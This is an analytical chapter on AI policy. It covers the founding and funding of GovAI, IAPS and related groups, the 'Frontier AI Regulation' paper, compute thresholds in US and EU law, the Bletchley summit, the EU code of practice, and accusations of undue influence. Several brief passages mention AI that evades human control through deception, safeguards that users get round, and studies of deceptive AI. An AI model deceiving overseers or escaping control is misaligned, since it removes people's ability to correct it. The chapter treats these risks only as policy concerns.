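Rethink Priorities launched the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in 2023, building on its existing AI governance team. Peter Wildeford co-founded both organizations. Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* gives the institute's mission as reducing the risks of developing and deploying frontier AI.

IAPS began under the charitable status of Rethink Priorities, its fiscal sponsor, much as GovAI had relied on the Centre for Effective Altruism after leaving Oxford. Fiscal sponsorship saves a new organisation months of work but ties it to its sponsor's finances and reputation, as the people running projects at Effective Ventures had just learned.

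IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* describes the institute's three teams. One worked on American regulation, including how to set up an agency for advanced AI and how to update its rules quickly but carefully. Another studied computing power, starting with the effects of US export controls on chips. A third covered China and international agreements. The staff worked in San Francisco, Washington, London and Oxford.

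IAPS described itself as nonpartisan and refused money from for-profit organisations, which protected it from one obvious conflict of interest with AI companies. It also wrote briefings at the request of decision-makers and did not publish all its work, so outsiders cannot judge its influence from its publications alone.

### The case for regulating frontier AI

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published in July 2023, is the best-known policy paper to come out of this network. It argued that governments should set special rules for the most capable models. Its six lead authors worked at GovAI, CLTR, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two of them, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, had worked with Dafoe's group before joining OpenAI. Another 18 people contributed, though listed authors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

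The paper is about *foundation models*, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. It calls such a model "frontier AI" if the model could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Such capabilities include enabling a non-expert to make a new biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The word "could" matters because many of the proposed rules apply before anyone knows what a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues did not think any model already in use had reached this level.

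They argue that three features of these models make ordinary regulation inadequate:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** A model may acquire a dangerous skill that its developer neither predicted nor noticed.
- **Deployment safety.** Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model after its release, since users keep finding ways round its safeguards.
- **Proliferation.** A model is a computer file, so once somebody publishes or steals it, others can copy it and remove the safeguards.

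Critics have challenged the claim about unexpected capabilities. As developers use more computing power, a model's average error in predicting text falls fairly smoothly, but its performance on a particular task may jump. Some researchers call these jumps a mirage created by how success is measured. If a mathematics test gives marks only for exact answers, a model that has been getting steadily closer will seem to improve all at once. Anderljung and colleagues reply that exact success is often what matters, as when a self-driving car either crashes or does not. A smoother measure might have given a warning, but researchers often don't know beforehand which measure to use. That is a good reason to test models before release, but it doesn't show that prediction is impossible, and Anderljung and colleagues themselves call for more research on it.

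Anderljung and colleagues propose three building blocks for regulating frontier models. Governments, companies and outside experts would first agree on safety standards. Developers would then have to give regulators information about their models, with legal protection for whistleblowers. Finally, somebody would need the power to enforce the standards by punishing violations or by requiring a licence to release a frontier model, and perhaps to develop one. At a minimum, a developer would assess a model's dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and keep watching for new risks afterwards.

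A licensing system could also protect the companies that already lead the industry. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge this, and they list regulatory capture, in which the industry bends rules in its own favour, among the main dangers of their proposal. Seven of the 24 authors themselves gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that governments limit private influence and consult academics and civil society before acting. This is sensible, but governments would still have the difficult task of regulating companies whose expertise they need.

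The main argument of Anderljung and colleagues' paper does not require longtermism. An official who cared only about attacks in the next ten years could accept all of it. The paper also says that governments should urgently address the harms of existing AI systems, and that its proposed rules would add to those efforts. But a hiring tool that discriminated against women would fall outside its definition of frontier AI, so the proposal reflects the safety camp's priorities without relying on the camp's philosophy.

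### Why regulators count computing operations

Developers need a clear way to tell whether a law applies to them. A standard such as "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" doesn't provide one, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Another possible standard is *training compute*, the total number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. Anderljung and colleagues made no firm recommendation, but one option in their appendix was to cover any foundation model trained with more than a set number of operations, for example 10²⁶. They estimated that this much compute would cost around $100 million or more, so the threshold would exempt universities and small companies.

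*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Heim and Koessler, who both worked at GovAI, sets out the case for compute thresholds in more detail. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, which makes them more useful to criminals and leads more people to rely on them. A developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can help check the amount used without seeing the model's data or design. Evading a threshold is also hard, because a developer who uses less compute will usually end up with a weaker model.

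Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At full speed, one would complete about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. A company with 10,000 of them would need a little over five weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations and about a year to reach 10²⁶. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed.

Training compute is still a crude measure of danger, because a large model may be harmless and a small one dangerous. When researchers used a drug-discovery system to look for poisons, it identified more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues mention this case and suggest separate rules for such specialised systems, which a general compute threshold would miss. Someone could also take a published model just below the threshold and train it further.

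The right threshold also changes over time. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but if experience shows that models just above it are safe, regulators should raise it. Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others, questioned in 2024 whether compute was a good enough guide to risk and warned that thresholds might soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked what thresholds are for. In their view, crossing one should bring a model to the regulator's attention, and tests of the model should then determine what its developer must do.

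This answer works for a rule that mainly requires reports and tests, but it is less convincing on which compute to count. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to ignore the training that developers do after the main run, since it usually added only about 1% to the total compute. Developers have since put far more compute into this later stage, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at practice tasks. A rule that ignored this stage would now miss much of what makes a model capable.

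### A worked example

A common rule of thumb lets anyone estimate a model's training compute from two numbers. *Parameters* are the adjustable values in the model, and *tokens* are the words or parts of words in its training data. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about two operations to make a prediction, and in about four more to work out how to improve. This gives:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

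Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The table compares it with two hypothetical models.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (US)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented smaller model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
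| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Invented larger model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

A model with 405 billion parameters crosses the EU's threshold after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens and the American one after about 41 trillion. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula should count only the parameters in use.

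Heim and Koessler report that the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers would cross the tenfold gap between the thresholds, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, in only about 20 months.

### Two thresholds with different fates

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act's threshold that December, and the Act became law in 2024.

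| | US executive order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Immediate effect | The developer must report to the government | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" |
| Main duties | Tell the government about planned and current training, the security of the model and the results of safety tests | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity |
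| What happened | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 | The duties began to apply in August 2025 |

The order provisionally set the American threshold at 10²⁶ operations and directed the Commerce Department to write a better technical definition. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the provisional threshold was 10²³. The order required companies to share information but gave the government no general power to stop a release. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. California kept the 10²⁶ threshold in its law SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that number of operations.

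The European threshold is part of a statute, so new leaders could not remove it immediately. A company whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. Since August 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to fine companies that break these rules.

Both governments used compute to decide which models needed closer attention, much as Heim and Koessler recommended, but neither adopted the licences that Anderljung and colleagues had discussed.

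### Did GovAI's research shape these rules?

GovAI's 2024 report says that its work was "directly informing policymaking processes across the UK, Europe, and the US". Its research resembles the two thresholds, but the dates and the legal texts support a more modest claim than crediting GovAI with both.

Heim and Koessler published their paper in May 2024, after Biden had signed the order and EU negotiators had settled on 10²⁵. The paper cannot have caused the thresholds, but it may have helped officials apply or defend them.

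*Frontier AI Regulation* is a better candidate. It came out almost four months before the order, and its revised version of November 2023 contains the same figure, 10²⁶. But that revision is dated eight days after the order, so the match does not show who had the figure first. Even if an earlier version contained it, officials could have heard the figure directly from leading AI companies, which had staff among the paper's authors and were also talking to the White House. Anderljung and colleagues also presented the figure only as an example.

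The case is weaker in Europe. The EU chose a different number, and the European Parliament voted for duties on the makers of foundation models in June 2023, a few weeks before the paper appeared. Proposals for licensing were also circulating by then. In May, Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested to the US Senate that powerful models be licensed.

Neither the executive order nor the AI Act cites the paper, but this proves little, because laws seldom cite research and officials may use an idea without naming its source. Even a citation would be weak evidence, since civil servants often decide what to do and then look for a paper that supports it. Establishing influence would require a draft that changed after GovAI's advice, or an account from the officials who chose the thresholds. On present evidence, GovAI's researchers helped to develop the idea of a compute threshold and make it respectable,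 but nobody can confidently attribute either threshold to them.

### From the Taskforce to Bletchley

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models with £100 million in initial funding. The taskforce, renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce by September, recruited technical specialists to test models for dangerous capabilities. Leung joined it from OpenAI. After the Bletchley summit that November, it became the AI Safety Institute, which was later renamed the AI Security Institute.

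The summit brought governments, companies and researchers together at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The official list of participants included GovAI, CLTR and Open Philanthropy. It also included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which are better known for their work on AI's present harms. The safety camp was well represented, though the list is evidence only that the government wanted these groups to attend.

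The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU supported, comes closer to showing a shared way of thinking. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models through deliberate misuse or loss of control, both central concerns in *Frontier AI Regulation*. But the Declaration defines the frontier by comparison with the best existing models, while the paper's main definition depends on dangerous capabilities. The Declaration also includes some specialised systems that the paper excludes, and it mentions bias and privacy. British officials evidently used a vocabulary that GovAI had helped to spread, but they did not simply adopt its paper.

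GovAI worked more closely with the British government in 2024, lending staff to the technology department and the safety institute and writing with the institute about *safety cases*. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a developer might argue that a model is too weak at hacking to add much to the risk of cyberattacks. If the model gets better at hacking, that argument fails and the developer needs another, such as one showing that the model's safeguards work.

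In October 2024 GovAI and CLTR held a workshop on the government's planned frontier AI bill. The government had not introduced the bill by the end of the year, despite the two groups' frequent contact with officials.

The summits also gave GovAI a role in advising companies. In Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks defining what level of risk was unacceptable and how they would stay below it. GovAI gave some of these companies feedback on their frameworks and designed a scheme for grading them. In November, GovAI and the safety institute held a conference on the frameworks, where about 100 people from companies, universities and civil society discussed 51 papers. Companies had good reason to want expert advice on a new kind of document, but an organisation that helps to write frameworks may find it harder to criticise them.

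### The EU code of practice

GovAI's most direct documented role in rule-making was in Brussels. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. In September 2024 the European Commission named 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who was a vice-chair of the group on how companies should manage risk internally. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group, and Anka Reuel of Stanford University was the other vice-chair. Other GovAI staff advised the Commission's Joint Research Centre on which models the Act should cover.

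A vice-chair helps decide what goes into a draft, so holding the post is much stronger evidence of influence than a citation or an invitation. But Anderljung was one of 13 chairs and vice-chairs, and almost a thousand companies, other organisations and academics also took part. The experts had no say over the 10²⁵ threshold, which was already law.

The Commission published the final code in July 2025. Signatories that develop models with systemic risk agree to write a safety framework, test their models, let outside evaluators examine them in many cases, and report serious incidents. These commitments resemble the safety standards in *Frontier AI Regulation*, although AI companies had already adopted some of them voluntarily. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, which the law allows, but it must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

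## 2023 to 2026: accusations of undue influence and the replies

By September 2024, when Markus Anderljung began work on the EU's code of practice, critics had spent a year questioning the role of people from this network in government. They made four accusations: that donors had bought their agenda a place in government, that talk of catastrophe drew attention away from the harms AI already causes, that the resulting rules would favour the largest AI companies, and that a closed community was judging its own evidence. Later attacks came mostly from Republicans and technology investors, who accused the network of trying to overregulate the industry.

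### Horizon's fellows in Washington

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find policy jobs for a year or two. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the findings. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was directing Congress's work on AI, and his three main allies on AI each had a fellow working with them. Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees involved in writing AI rules.

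The arrangement was legal, because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in the federal government. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still called it a conflict of interest and complained that the AI industry was putting its staff into Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, so it is not part of the AI industry. But it had ties to AI companies, including a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017.

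Horizon's co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy had incubated the fellowship and given almost $3 million for its 2022 class, but Zwetsloot said he had run it independently from the start. After about ten weeks of part-time training, fellows and host offices chose each other and decided what the fellows would work on. Some of this work, such as checking AI tools for fairness or helping to run a government programme of free COVID tests, had little to do with human extinction. Zwetsloot said Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. He also said some former employees of AI companies were quite critical of the industry because of what they had seen there. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy,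 also dismissed the idea that the funder had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows, according to The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*.

The evidence shows that Open Philanthropy got the programme started and that fellows worked beside people writing AI policy, but not that anyone told the fellows what to recommend. Lazzaro names no bill that a fellow changed. Lazzaro also exaggerates in calling the influence covert, since Horizon had publicly announced that its 2023 fellows were starting work in agencies and congressional offices, and the Daily Caller News Foundation reproduced the announcement in its own article on the network.

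Even so, a donor can influence policy without giving instructions. The fellowship that became Horizon fitted Muehlhauser's advice that longtermists should become credible and well placed in policy. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology, but people who already worry about advanced AI may be more likely to hear about the programme and apply. Its effects may also outlast the placements, since Founders Pledge's appraisal for donors, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, found that everyone who had completed the fellowship so far had stayed in policy or public service. The accusation is therefore convincing if it means donors helped people with a particular set of concerns enter government, but much less convincing if it means they dictated policy.

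Zwetsloot wanted Horizon to have many funders, but its tax records make it hard to tell whether it has become less dependent on Open Philanthropy's donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists two grants from 2024, totaling $10.9 million, from the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts through which donors recommend grants to charities, and the records do not name those donors.

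### RAND and Biden's executive order

Politico also examined RAND, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the US government and whose president, Jason Matheny, had worked at FHI and the Georgetown centre. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, which Matheny used for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy added $10.5 million that October, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Other gifts included $14 million for biosecurity, $6 million for RAND's centre on technology and security policy, and $2.5 million in May 2025, which is listed in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Matheny had discretion over how to spend at least seven such gifts, worth $46 million in all.

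In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The following September Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding details and setting out the main evidence (Cruz 2024). Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped the White House with the order. A RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions, but Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which set the reporting rules for large models. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before it was issued.

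RAND's influence on the order is therefore much better documented than GovAI's, since Politico described actual drafts and identified the section they were for.

It is less clear that the donations bought this influence. RAND receives several hundred million dollars a year, mostly from government, and the White House had reasons to consult it whoever its donors were. Matheny had worked in the White House before moving to RAND. The $10.5 million gift came in the month Biden signed the order, so it can have paid for little, if any, of the drafting. The earlier gift may have helped RAND build its AI expertise, but Open Philanthropy seems mainly to have backed someone it trusted who already had access to officials. Horizon differs because Open Philanthropy started the programme and paid for its first fellows.

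### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In a 2023 essay in Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two prominent members of the ethics camp, accused AI companies of using pseudoscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, explained how this could happen in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast interview with Hendrix (2024). She argued that policymakers have limited time, and if they spend it on preventing an AI-assisted biological attack that might never have happened, they lose the chance to test solutions people have already proposed for existing problems.

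In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such a shift happens in public opinion. They ran three online survey experiments in February, May and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. Half of the second group were British, and all the other participants were American. Some read five headlines, with opening lines, about existential threats from AI. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news stories in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

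Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how serious they would be. The table gives the main effects of reading about existential risk. A p-value indicates how surprising a result would be if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as good evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and some could have appeared true by chance.

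| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
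| Seriousness of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, although this effect was less certain when the third study used a ten-point scale. Only one result in the table supports the distraction claim. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated immediate harms 0.42 points out of ten less serious. That result narrowly missed the usual standard of evidence, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in every group of the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

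A post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments can't support such a broad conclusion. Survey respondents can score extinction higher without scoring discrimination lower, but a Senate committee that adds a hearing on biological weapons may have to drop one on discrimination. The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines, while officials may hear the same warnings for years from advisers they see every day. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more cautiously that the findings count against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

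Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public campaigns, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, the network's influence on policy probably owes little to public alarm, though the network could still affect what officials choose to work on.

Evidence about those officials is mixed. According to Hendrix, Schumer went round the room at one of his AI forums and tried to get everyone to estimate the probability that AI would cause doom. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. British officials defended this emphasis by saying that national governments and existing international processes could deal better with bias and misinformation.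 But Biden's executive order covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models, and in the second half of 2023 members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights.

Charitable funding for work on AI's present harms also continued. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a three-year grant of $1.33 million. Ford's previous grant to the group, in 2021, was $0.57 million over five years. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

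These examples show that the two concerns can grow together, but not how much more officials would have done about discrimination if nobody had talked about extinction. The comparison is harder because ChatGPT drew attention to AI of every kind. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a related argument against the claim that talk of existential risk produced hype and investment, which is that ChatGPT may have caused the investment, and the investment then caused the worry. A better test would compare how congressional offices with and without Horizon fellows divided their time before and after the fellows arrived. For now, the strong version of the distraction claim, in which concern about present harms collapses, looks false, but a smaller shift in officials' time remains plausible.

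### Would the rules favour large AI companies?

Deborah Raji, who researches how to audit AI systems, argued that a licensing system would benefit the few companies able to comply with it. The New American quotes her warning that licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Much of the cost of compliance, such as lawyers, security specialists and safety tests, is the same whatever a company's size, so it takes a larger share of a small company's income.

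The network's links to AI companies made this suspicion more serious. Cruz pointed out in his letter that Matheny had joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, and that Tasha McCauley, who worked at RAND, had recently sat on OpenAI's board. McCauley had also advised GovAI. Staff of AI companies had helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*.

However, neither Biden's order nor the EU's AI Act introduced the licences that Raji feared, and their compute thresholds exempted most small companies. A start-up trying to catch up with OpenAI could still be at a disadvantage, because it would cross the same threshold with much less revenue to pay for compliance. Developers could also find it harder to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let others run and modify it, if they had to control how people later used the model. Raji's argument is therefore strongest against licensing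 and strict limits on open models, and weaker against a duty to report tests.

The companies' behaviour only partly supports the accusation. OpenAI supported licensing, as we would expect from a company that hoped to gain from it. But large technology companies have also spent heavily to defeat rules they dislike. According to Lazzaro, federal lobbying in 2022 cost Microsoft, Meta, Google, Apple and Amazon almost $69 million between them, on all issues including AI. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation. The comparison is imperfect because an adviser inside a senator's office may have more influence than a lobbyist outside it, but large companies did not need Horizon to get their views to lawmakers.

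### A community that judges its own evidence

The most detailed academic criticism came from Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton, whose 2024 paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined how the AI safety community sustains itself through its social, intellectual and organisational habits. They began the research in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's money was spreading through the field. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors took grants from Bankman-Fried's fund to get a term off teaching, without looking into the ideas behind the money.

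The study treats the camp as an *epistemic community*, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues examined four of its activities:

- **Web forums and careers advice** bring newcomers in, introduce them to the same ideas and direct them towards certain jobs.
- **Forecasting** turns beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive, and how dangerous it will be, into numbers.
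- **AI safety research** turns the community's moral concerns into technical problems and papers.
- **Prize competitions** pay people to work on questions that the community considers important.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, meaning that the researchers observed the community's practices directly. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the four activities reinforce one another. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, take advice from a forum, join an AI company and then write for the same forum. As members move into companies, universities and policy organisations, they bring the community's assumptions with them. The 2026 paper adds that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that its close networks and shared jargon create a risk of intellectual monoculture.

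The study is good evidence of how people enter the safety camp and learn to think like its members, but weaker evidence about governance researchers. Some of them found their careers through the same forums and advisers, and many use the same forecasts, but none of the four activities is the daily work of a policy institute. A related project by the same team, announced by Princeton CITP, studied people working on the technical problem of alignment. Neither project traced how a report at GovAI or CLTR went from first draft to a minister. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine the ethics camp in depth, so their study cannot be used to judge which camp is more insular.

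The special issue of *First Monday* that published the study had some of the same features. Jenna Burrell, one of its editors, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Several papers had been hard to publish elsewhere, and earlier reviewers had objected that they were too negative or too general about the people they discussed. Like the safety researchers, the critics responded by creating a more sympathetic place to publish. This is a reason for outsiders to check both groups' work, though it doesn't show that either group is wrong.

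Transformer, a publication funded mainly by the safety camp's largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), later made some of the same criticisms. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* discloses this funding and reports that Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. Much of the research appears on forums or as preprints, without formal peer review. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding academic venues. Some said that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, while others said that they did not know how to write academic papers or were too busy.

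Working this way is fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere, and even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. But speed also has drawbacks. Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability kept rediscovering existing methods. Other researchers compared studies of deceptive AI with the ape language research of fifty years ago, in which scientists hoping to find language read too much into the animals' behaviour.

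There is also evidence against the charge of groupthink. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, reported more disagreement than an outsider might expect, including opposition to the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over. Some interviewees counted insularity among the community's mistakes. Muehlhauser had found similar disagreement about which policies would help. People can agree that catastrophe is an important subject and still disagree deeply about what to do, though those who share that belief may not notice how much they take for granted.

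Transformer's examples also come almost entirely from technical research. Policy proposals usually meet more outside criticism, because civil servants, lawyers and companies with opposing interests examine them before they become law. Sara Hooker's dispute with GovAI over compute thresholds, for instance, took place in public. Private briefings get less of this scrutiny, as do basic assumptions about future AI's abilities, which few officials can check for themselves. The evidence therefore supports the accusation of insularity well for the safety camp as a whole, but much less directly for its governance institutes.

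### Republicans and investors join the critics

In his letter of September 2024, Cruz used many of the same facts as the earlier critics for a different purpose. He accused the Biden administration of using AI safety as an excuse to control speech, and linked RAND's work on the order to its research on misinformation. He also said that the order would discourage innovation while protecting established companies. Both can be true, since a rule can burden a whole industry but burden newcomers most. But the evidence for his censorship claim was thin, because the reporting rules in section 4 concerned how companies trained, secured and tested powerful models.

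The letter also contained two errors about the network. It called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", although Moskovitz and Tuna provide most of its money. It also described Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's trust, but according to Anthropic he had left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

Conservative media framed the story in partisan terms. The Daily Caller News Foundation called Open Philanthropy "left-wing" when it repeated Politico's findings in 2023, and the Washington Examiner later presented Horizon as a way effective altruists had gained influence. Yet two of the three Schumer allies who had fellows, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, were Republicans.

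After Trump returned to office in January 2025, this view of the network had supporters in the White House. That October David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, publicly accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to capture regulators, and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Sacks used the idea of regulatory capture to argue for fewer rules, whereas the ethics camp had used it to argue for different ones, including stronger protection against present harms.

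Investors also spent money directly on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025, drew money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, among others. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on frontier AI and was running for Congress. According to *The Influence Machine*, one of the fund's subsidiaries spent more than $4.4 million against him. Some advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the US immigration authorities, even though a Palantir co-founder was among the fund's backers. Brockman's support for the fund counts against the theory that frontier regulation simply serves the leading companies, since he helped lead one of them and was paying to oppose politicians who promoted such regulation.

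Horizon told its conservative critics, much as it had told Politico, that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideological alignment. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon also says it takes no money from governments or companies. IAPS had followed similar policies since its launch.

These policies are a reasonable answer to the charge of working for AI companies, but not to the charge of depending on one philanthropic network. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* traced IAPS's early money back to Open Philanthropy through Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million in the previous year to study AI governance.

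## 2024 to 2026: how the organisations describe themselves and who funds them

In April 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $11.5 million over two years to IAPS, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* (2025). That is more than four times the $2.7 million that Semafor had traced from Open Philanthropy to AI governance work at Rethink Priorities. The same year, IAPS told the White House that its research "enhances national competitiveness". GovAI and CLTR also describe their work in terms that don't depend on caring about the far future. Both take money from donors who have long funded work on existential risk.

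### Statements of purpose since 2021

GovAI's language changed the most. In its 2021 notice about leaving Oxford, it told effective altruists that it had considered setting up a nonprofit to support "the longtermist AI governance community". GovAI now says on its website that the "central focus" of its research is "threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security", including more extreme threats in the future. It also supports research on unemployment, inequality, lack of privacy and unaccountable decisions by companies, which are closer to the ethics camp's concerns. GovAI says it includes them because the solutions to many of AI's risks are "intertwined". A power to audit AI companies, for example, could help a regulator find discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities.

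The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) describes its work in still more general terms in its annual reports. In early 2025 it said its mission was to "help institutions make better AI governance decisions". A year later, its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) changed this to "help decision-makers navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI". Ben Garfinkel, the director, introduces each report with a letter, and neither letter mentions effective altruism or longtermism. The first does mention biological weapons and the possibility that people will struggle to control AI. In the second, Garfinkel recalls that GovAI's founders expected AI to transform the world over the following decades, which was speculative at the time, and writes that the transformation has begun.

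In its account of former fellows' careers, the 2025 report also mentions work in "other fields (including AI safety more broadly)". This is poor evidence that GovAI has left the AI safety community, because "other fields" suggests that AI governance is separate from AI safety, while "more broadly" suggests that it is part of it.

CLTR's language has hardly changed. *Future Proof* was already about "extreme risks" in June 2021. The Future of Life Institute's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* (December 2023) says that CLTR's mission is to "transform global resilience to extreme risks", and Open Philanthropy uses almost the same words. Donors wrote both descriptions, but the close match suggests that the wording came from CLTR. CLTR's own account of its origins names effective altruism among its inspirations.

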